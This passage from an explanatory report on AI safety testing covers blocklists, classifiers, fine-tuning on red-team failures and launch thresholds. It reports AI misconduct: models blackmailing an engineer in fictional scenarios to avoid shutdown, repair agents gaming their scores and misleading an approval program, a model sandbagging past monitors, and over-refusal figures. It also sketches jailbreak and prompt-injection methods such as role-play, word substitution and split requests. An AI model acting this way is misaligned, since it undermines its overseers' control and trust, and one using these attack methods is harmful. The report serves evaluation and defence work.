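None of the three phrases is harmful in itself. Jones's complaint concerned the pictures the model drew in response, so a filter on the pictures would have addressed the problem more directly. Blocking the phrases also stopped harmless requests. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that the tool responded to a request for an image of "a pro choice person" by saying that some words "may be automatically blocked", which suggests simple word matching. The Decoder noted that violent car crashes and Disney characters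 were still a problem. The press reports give no failure rates from before and after the change, so they don't show how much harmful output it prevented.

### Training a filter on test failures

To build a filter, the developer first labels each confirmed failure with the rule it broke. The invented example has only 52 failures, too few for training, so a language model writes variants of each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic produced training data this way for filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A model without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for each kind. Software then translated and paraphrased these texts and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

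A hundred variants of each of the 52 failures would give the hypothetical developer 5,200 training examples, but the filter might still do badly on attacks unlike any of the original failures.

The developer also needs acceptable texts that closely resemble the failures. For harassment, these might include a novelist's scene with a school bully or a teacher's question about insults. Without them, training could produce a filter that blocks the whole subject. Anthropic's list, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining the properties of household ones. Sharma and colleagues consider such permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, and also trained the filters on large collections of ordinary requests.

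After training, the developer chooses the filter's threshold. Anthropic's output filter rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off as soon as the score passes the threshold. During one test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one attacker seemed to have defeated the whole system as a result. Testers therefore need to attack the finished product as well as the filter.

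*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared blocklists and filters built from the same few failures. Each defence drew on one or more successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each kind. For the blocklist, another model wrote regular expressions and refined them until they matched the attacks but few harmless prompts. For the filter, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an existing model for screening prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

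With one example of each kind of attack, the regular expressions and the filter each cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15, and the filter cut it by a factor of more than 240. The researchers then changed the attacks in ways that neither defence had been built for. The filter still reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 15, but the regular expressions lost much more of their effect. Across both sets of attacks, about 12% succeeded when the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added variants of those examples.

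There were few extra refusals, but the researchers measured them on user queries from which others had already removed inappropriate content. Few of the remaining queries would have been close to being inappropriate, so extra refusals could be more common on sensitive subjects. The researchers also fixed the changed attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting until something worked. Peng and colleagues add that a developer must notice an attack before it can respond, so this approach suits harms where a single failure does limited damage. It would therefore suit harassment better than weapons.

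### What a filter does to ordinary traffic

Most requests are legitimate, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose that a product receives 1,000,000 requests a day and that 1,000 of them violate the policy. A filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% gives:

violating requests stopped = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

legitimate requests blocked = 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

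The filter blocks between five and six legitimate requests for every violating one it stops. Its precision is 900 out of 5,895, or about 15%. Other thresholds for the same filter might give these results:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Violating requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
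| High | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 999 | 43% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops 50 more violating requests but also blocks about 15,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for weapons but hardly for rude jokes, so a developer might set a separate threshold for each policy area.

To estimate a false positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, a developer would need about 19,000 legitimate requests, separate from the adversarial test.

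A second check can greatly reduce the number of legitimate requests that are blocked. The system could pass the 5,895 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them all. If that classifier caught 95% of the violating requests and wrongly blocked 5% of the legitimate ones, the system would stop 855 violating requests and block only about 250 legitimate ones. The figure of 250 is probably optimistic, because requests that one classifier has wrongly flagged are harder than average for another.

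### Whether a 90% filter cuts 8% to 0.8%

A developer might expect a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests to cut the invented model's violation rate from 8% to 0.8%. It would do so only if it caught 90% of the particular requests on which the model fails:

remaining violation rate = violation rate × share of those failures that the filter misses

Suppose the filter blocks 900 of the 1,000 adversarial prompts. The remaining violation rate depends on how many of the model's 80 failures are among the 100 prompts that get through.

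| Relation between the errors | Failures among the 100 prompts | Remaining violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and model err independently | 8 | 0.8% |
| Half the failures get past the filter | 40 | 4.0% |
| All the failures get past the filter | 80 | 8.0% |

In the last case, the model would have handled all 900 blocked prompts safely anyway, so the filter achieves nothing. Some overlap is likely, because a disguise that gets a request past the model's training may also get it past an input filter. The overlap can also be smaller than chance would produce. For example, a long role-play might lead the model to write something so plainly violent that an output filter catches it every time.

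Developers can try to make the errors more independent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards" (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how different filters' errors overlap, using about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of Anthropic's models. They compared separate language models, fine-tuned as classifiers, with a probe, a much simpler classifier that uses the numbers the protected model computes while it answers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and took less compute to run. The researchers chose each pair's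 weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly favours every pair, but equal weights did nearly as well for the pair with the probe.

The direct way to measure the remaining rate is to run the same prompts with the filter off and then on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work, reports such a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% without filters to 4.4% with them, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is the share to use in the formula, at least for attacks of that kind.

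### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In Anthropic's first trial of the filters, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

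The version that cut the success rate to 4.4% was less strict and needed less computing power, though still 23.7% more than the unprotected model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a real increase. If the estimate is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

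In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with these filters, this time by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. In the last two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, so rewording can defeat a trained filter as well as a blocklist. Anthropic points out that it left the filters unchanged during the test, but in normal use could have updated them after the first successes. Participants also got feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker would not have.

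Further testing showed why separate input and output filters were vulnerable. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. This required 50% more compute, so they screened all traffic with a classifier that used less compute and ran the exchange classifier only on what the first one flagged. In the final system, a probe does the screening. The table compares these systems with a rebuilt version of the older design. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

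| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly saves a lot of computation. In the final system, it passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to the computation for one of Anthropic's large models.

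The improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found serious jailbreaks in the final system at about a quarter of the older design's rate, but the final system's rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the two systems were equally secure, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final one had at most one of their 14 serious jailbreaks, given its share of the attempts. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

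The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe.

### OpenAI's classifiers and filters that use a written policy

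OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model, the safety reasoner, identifies which part of OpenAI's threat list an answer falls under and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For the two larger models in the family, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer during a separate check, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI must train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ.

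OpenAI reports that its safeguards had an early recall (true positive rate) of 93.5% on key prompts by experts attempting six tasks related to new biological threats. On a different set of severe biology prompts, the flagship model alone responded safely 94.3% of the time. Multiplying the two error rates (6.5% and 5.7%) doesn't establish that only about 0.4% of harmful requests succeed, because nobody has shown that the safeguards catch 93.5% of the model's failures on the second set.

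OpenAI also reports that its cyber safeguards for the flagship block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. Some of that increase could come from a lower threshold for blocking, which would also stop more legitimate work. The company acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. When it finds a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and retests. For the later Astra model, OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which helps catch new filters that reopen old gaps.

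A developer with few labelled failures can instead use a model that applies a written policy directly. In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version. The developer supplies the policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy. To change what it blocks, the developer edits the policy instead of training a new filter. The safety reasoner in GPT-5.6 is a similar model.

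OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 with reasoning. The score sounds low because the test applied several policies to each text and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. A model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would score about 46%. On an older public moderation test, the larger and smaller versions both reached an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and true positive rate, and reaches 100% only if both do.

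OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than such a model, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. To deal with the second problem, it uses small classifiers to choose which texts the larger model assesses, and sometimes runs that assessment after the user has received the answer. The invented developer, with only 52 confirmed failures, could start with a model of this type and have people check a sample of its verdicts. As checked verdicts accumulate, the developer could use them as labels to train its own faster filter.

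## Fine-tuning on failures and testing again

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, whereas blocklists and filters leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore improve answers to requests that nobody has listed. It can also damage abilities that the developer didn't intend to change, so the model has to be tested again afterwards.

### From a failure to a training example

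Engineers start with a failure that a reviewer has confirmed, such as the response in which the model played a school bully and mocked a classmate's weight. Someone who knows the policy then writes a target response to show what the model should do instead. A flat refusal is the easiest to write, but the policy may allow a better answer, such as declining to mock a real person and offering to write a scene with invented characters. For some training methods, engineers also pair the bad response with the good one and include a grade that shows which is better.

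A person or a language model then writes variants of the failure, and engineers add harmless look-alikes, as when training a filter. For fine-tuning, each look-alike also needs a helpful answer. For example, a drama teacher who asks for a bully's lines in a school play should get them.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that automates most of this process, starting from a single unsafe response. The agent proposes categories of request that might cause the same failure, each at most two changes away from an earlier category. For each category, it writes 20 harmful requests, then replaces their harmful elements to get 20 benign ones. Ten rounds produced roughly 1,100 requests of each kind. The agent uses 70% of the data for training and 20% for validation, to choose the training settings. It keeps the remaining 10%, drawn from categories that differ from those in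 training, for a final test.

Splitting the prompts by category matters because a random split would put rewordings of the same failure in both the training and test sets. A model trained on nine of them would probably handle the tenth.

Training on a narrow set of examples can also make a model lose other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by mixing in ordinary training data and by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But settings that worked for one open model, Qwen 2.5, cut the score of another, Llama 3.1, from 46% to 12% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The agent avoided this on Llama by devoting 85% of its training to ordinary data, but the failure rate then fell by only slightly more than two percentage points.

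After each training run, the agent measures failures on harmful requests, over-cautious answers to benign ones and scores on ability tests. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the repaired Qwen model failed on 5.3% of the final test and was over-cautious on 1.1% of the benign requests. On a sycophancy test by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, which is a real improvement but a much weaker result. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the agent's final test may be easier than an outside one because the agent also wrote the training data.

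### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt and its target response, and training raises the probability that the model would write that response. It does so by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log P(target response | prompt)

Preference training uses the graded pairs. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a copy from before the training:

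loss = −log σ(β × (change in log P(better response) − change in log P(worse response)))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the earlier copy. At the start both changes are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it can fall while both responses become less likely, and the model may then give a third answer that nobody graded.

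Reinforcement learning needs no target response. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader's mistakes therefore affect training. If the grader misses a certain kind of insult, the model may learn to write that kind, and a retest with the same grader would miss those insults too.

The best method seems to depend on the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose how to repair small open models. The agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers in 98% of their attempts to fix sycophancy, and used preference training in 95% of their attempts to fix power seeking. For jailbreaks, they switched from supervised to preference training once preference training gave better results. Larger training sets did not improve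 the scores.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes an early, well-documented use of this process on a family of small Microsoft models. Microsoft repeated a cycle of five stages:

1. Engineers prepared safety data from public sources and from the red team's findings.
2. They trained the model on it, mixed with ordinary data, using supervised training and then DPO.
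3. They ran safety and quality tests and chose which versions to send on.
4. An independent red team attacked those versions.
5. The engineers identified the remaining weaknesses and returned to the first stage.

The red team imitated low-skilled users, who ask directly for harmful content, and intermediate users, who try public jailbreaks, simple encodings and gradual escalation. Engineers turned the specific risks the team reported into supervised examples or preference pairs, whichever worked better.

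After several cycles, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's findings had guided the training, so this result mainly shows that the training worked against the kinds of attack the team had already used. A later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech when testers used role-play over several turns.

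The cycle also left a good deal of over-refusal. On a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the models compared as follows:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft attributes the pattern to a familiar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium. "Slightly" understates the difference, and the trade-off can't explain it, because Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3 while also refusing fewer unsafe ones.

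### OpenAI's automated attacker

Human testers can find failures but can't produce enough varied attacks to train a large model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one element, such as an email or part of a web page, and earns a reward if it causes a specified failure. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they can't succeed by refusing to do anything. Both sides train at the same time, so as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

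OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red internal because the model would be useful to criminals. In a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, and a difference in attempts may account for some of the gap. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It lowered a price, ordered a new item to sell at a loss and cancelled another customer's order.

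The training seems to have worked well against the attacks it used. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of injection that imitates the target model's reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and says it also tested for over-refusal.

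OpenAI measured these success rates in scenarios it had kept out of training, but with the same attacker that had produced the training attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained with the same approach, indirect injection failures fell 18-fold on the company's test with GPT-Red but only about threefold in Gray Swan's external test, which used a different attacker.

### From a lower rate to a safer model

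After a repair, a developer will want to argue that the failure rate improved, so the model is safer. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Both tests used the same policy, settings and safeguards, and the judge made the same mistakes in each.
2. The fall is too large to be chance.
3. The model improved on requests that played no part in the repair.
4. Attackers can't easily switch to a method that the repair doesn't cover.
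5. The model did not get worse in other policy areas, on legitimate requests or in general ability.

In the invented example, the developer fine-tunes the model on its confirmed failures and their variants, then reruns the original 1,000 prompts. It also has a separate team write 500 new prompts using the same instructions and mix of policy areas.

| Version | Prompts | Failures | Violation rate |
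|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 old | 80 | 8% |
| New | 1,000 old | 20 | 2% |
| New | 500 new | 30 | 6% |

On the old prompts, failures fell by three quarters, far more than chance could explain. But the training data included some of those prompts, so the model may have learned the right answers to them without learning the rule. The new prompts are a better guide, and on them the improvement is only two percentage points. Its standard error is:

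√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = 1.4 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the apparent gain could be due to chance. The developer can't yet claim that the model is safer on requests it hasn't seen.

The new prompts might also be harder than the old ones, despite the shared instructions. The developer should check by running the old version on them too. If the old version fails on 60 of the 500, the repair has halved the failure rate, and the interval for the drop of six percentage points (2.5 to 9.5) excludes zero. If the old version also fails on 30, there is no sign that the repair helped on anything but the old prompts.

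The judge needs checking as well. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the old version's acceptable responses. At that rate, it would flag about 30 of the new version's 1,000 responses even if none were failures. It flagged only 20, so its false positive rate has probably fallen. The developer has to label fresh samples of responses before correcting the new rates.

Rerunning only the 80 prompts that failed can exaggerate the improvement even more. If every prompt has an 8% chance of failing, about six of those 80 will fail again even without any repair, and the team will see failures fall by 92%. A related bias, from prompts written to break older models, probably explains part of the gap that OpenAI reports in its cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

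New prompts alone can't establish the fourth premise, because the people writing them don't adapt to the repair. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed fixed tests by adapting their attacks to those defences. To check the last premise, the developer reruns its 500 legitimate requests and its ability tests, then compares the old and new versions' results in each policy area.

### Regression sets and held-out tests

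The old and new prompts serve different purposes, and a team needs both.

| | Regression set | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To catch old failures that return | To estimate how often the model fails on unfamiliar attacks |
| Prompts | Every confirmed failure so far | New ones, from writers or attackers with no part in the repair |
| Use in training | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Good result | No failures | A low rate, with its margin of error |
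| Lifespan | Unlimited, and the set keeps growing | Until the results begin to guide repairs |

Software engineers use regression tests in the same way, to check that a change has not brought back an old fault. Since a model's answers vary, each prompt needs several runs. A prompt that still fails 10% of the time will pass a single run 90% of the time, but will pass 20 runs in a row only about 12% of the time. A perfect result on the regression set is not evidence that the model resists new attacks.

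OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on Astra and also attacked the model with its latest automated attackers. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data. This is a good design, but the combined rate can hide a difference between the two halves. Astra scored 91.5% on cybersecurity prompts, so 8.5% of the attacks succeeded. If all the successful attacks came from the held-out attacker, its success rate would be 17% and the familiar attacker's would be zero.

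OpenAI's multi-turn tests use only held-out attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those in training. These attackers also adapt to the model's answers, so Astra's improvement on these tests is better evidence of general robustness than its score on the fixed prompts. However, OpenAI chose both the training and test attackers.

A held-out test can understate a model's failure rate even if nobody trains on it, because a team may use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team produces 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 6%, and tests all of them on the same 500 held-out prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 4% by luck. A team that picks the version with that rate should test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

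Google's assurance evaluations are run at milestones by a group outside the development team. To protect these tests, Google manages the test data strictly and returns only high-level insights to training. In the invented example, the assurance group might tell engineers that the model is weak on role-play about harassment without showing them the 36 prompts that failed. The engineers would then have to write their own examples, and if the assurance rate fell, the repair would probably have taught the model something general. Google applies the same rule to classifiers because a filter can also overfit to test prompts. The invented developer has already used its 52 confirmed failures to build a filter, so its old prompts are no longer a fair test of the complete system.

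There is also a strong case for fine-tuning on every failure. If a developer knows a prompt that gets a model to encourage suicide, but leaves it out of fine-tuning to keep it as a test, the developer is knowingly releasing a dangerous fault. Attackers also share jailbreaks that work, so a known jailbreak is more likely to turn up in real use than an arbitrary new prompt. Good test prompts may be scarce in fields such as biology, where only experts can write them, but failures in those fields can also do the most harm.

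Google's practice conflicts with this less than it might seem, because its rule covers assurance evaluations, and it can use the weaknesses its red teams find for repairs right away. A developer could also score each held-out set once, move its failures to the regression set, train on them and commission new prompts for the next round. The invented developer would need 500 new prompts per round, which seems reasonable for fixing every known failure while still testing on prompts the model hasn't been trained on.

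### Training close to the test and more broadly

Anthropic has compared narrow and broad fixes for a serious failure. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to safety training in which nearly all the examples were ordinary chats without tool use. When a model acted as an agent, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from general text, including fiction about dangerous AI.

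The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to act unethically in scenarios much like the test. They then used responses that also explained the ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

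| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the target responses also mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and the rate was 19% without that step.

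The two approaches differed most on an automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The two models had looked equally safe in the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

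Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. They treat blackmail differently because they see it as a symptom of a broader problem. The harassment failures in the invented example could be narrow or broad. If they all come from one role-play template, training on variants of it may be enough. If they come from a general tendency to treat role-play as an excuse for cruelty to a real person, examples that explain why it isn't one might work better, though nobody has tested that here.

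The evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and tests, and the researchers tried many sets of training data before choosing the best. The audit is a useful second check, but it also has limits. In later work, Anthropic found agents in other simulated settings altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### Automated repair of ten failures

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole cycle of repair and retesting. For each of ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and social bias, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. It never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

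The score was the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If the invented model's safety rate rose from 92% to 98.8%, the repair would have closed 85% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero. A repair that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0%, although the ordinary average is 60%. When the researchers let agents work on only one test, the improvement did not extend to the other tests.

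For all ten failures, the top-ranked repair also improved the score on a test hidden from the agents. The researchers used that test to choose which repairs to examine further, so they needed another one for the final check. They used Petri, a program that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvements on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

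Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The rule was lenient because it applied only if the new model's confidence interval lay entirely below the old one's, and the two can overlap even when the loss is real. The rule covered over-refusal only in the experiments on larger models, not in those on small ones.

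For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a repair. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

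The agents also cheated. A monitoring program found 39 cases among 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked among the top three methods for its failure. The true number of cases may be higher, because another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them and it is unknown how many it missed.

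In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, used about 2,400 training examples to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

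*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects more broadly that much safety research involves vague tasks that are hard for people to check. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. Jailbreaks that produce weapon instructions are fairly easy to measure, but harassment is harder because an agent that improves the score may only be learning what one judge considers hateful.

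## Using safety rates in launch decisions

Suppose the hypothetical developer repairs its model again and turns on its blocklist and filters. An outside team writes 1,000 new prompts in the same mix of policy areas, and the complete system fails on 10 of them, a violation rate of 1.0% with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. Before the test, the developer had set a maximum violation rate of 2% for launch, so the product manager concludes that the system may launch.

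That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The prompts cover the harms that matter.
2. The judge is accurate.
3. Real attackers try no harder than the testers did.
4. The system the developer tested is the one it will ship.
5. The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
6. The threshold matches the amount of harm that is acceptable.

### From the test to real use

Nobody can write test prompts for a harm they haven't thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI built a test for this kind of behaviour only after the incident. A developer can't rule out gaps in its tests, but it can limit the product to what it has tested. The invented developer, which has tested only in English, could have its system decline requests in other languages for now.

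The judge could also have missed failures. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that an AI judge can overlook harmful content in a response that also carries a warning. If the judge raises no false alarms and the observed rate is 1.0%, it would have to miss more than half of the failures for the true rate to be above 2%, so a small error need not change the decision. But the interval extends to 1.8%, and at that rate missing about one failure in ten would be enough. The developer should therefore have people label a fresh sample before relying on the result.

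The outside team tried each prompt once. An attacker with ten tries per prompt could succeed on between 1.0% and 9.6% of them, depending on how the failures are spread across prompts. The product manager might reply that the company closes accounts after repeated violations, which slows attackers down, but people can open new accounts and share methods that work. A better reply would be a second test that allows more attempts than the company expects most attackers to make, or an estimate of what it costs to break the system.

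Products also change after their tests. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so the chatbot's test results don't show whether the agent is safe. Even versions with the same name can differ. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat that refused legitimate requests slightly more often in difficult tests. A developer can treat each new version, tool or setting as a new release and run the tests again.

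It is harder to be sure that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, though only in experiments that pushed the model to evade them. These experiments don't show that it tends to do so. In OpenAI's earlier study of warnings, models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production, so test results are still useful evidence. But six days after the Astra launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

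### How much harm a threshold allows

xAI, the developer of Grok, has published a numerical threshold. The August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework made it a condition of deployment that the system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, a class that included dangerous requests about biology and chemistry.

If 10,000 people each sent one such request and the system did exactly as well as in the test, a failure rate just under 5% would allow almost 500 answers. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries. The threshold might be stricter than necessary for rude jokes, but it seems much too loose for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

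xAI could reply that many answers to restricted queries would give an attacker little practical help, and that it has other safeguards. A public number also lets outsiders check whether the company has kept to it. But those points support the launch only with further evidence about how useful the answers are and how well the other safeguards work. The 5% figure doesn't provide that evidence.

What a threshold means also depends on how hard the test is. The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test that puts models under pressure to lie. A model just under that limit could still lie far less often in ordinary conversations, where a rate near 50% would make it useless.

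A developer can work out a threshold from the harm it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable violation rate = acceptable failures / expected harmful requests

The invented developer might make these estimates for a year of use:

| Harm | Expected harmful requests | Acceptable failures | Highest acceptable violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Fraud | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
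| Weapon instructions | 1,000 | 0.01 (one in 100 years) | 0.001% |

No single threshold works for all three. A 2% threshold would allow the system to give out weapon instructions 20 times a year. A 0.001% threshold would allow only 10 failures in a million harassment requests, and the developer could probably meet it only by refusing most conversations about insults, bullying and race.

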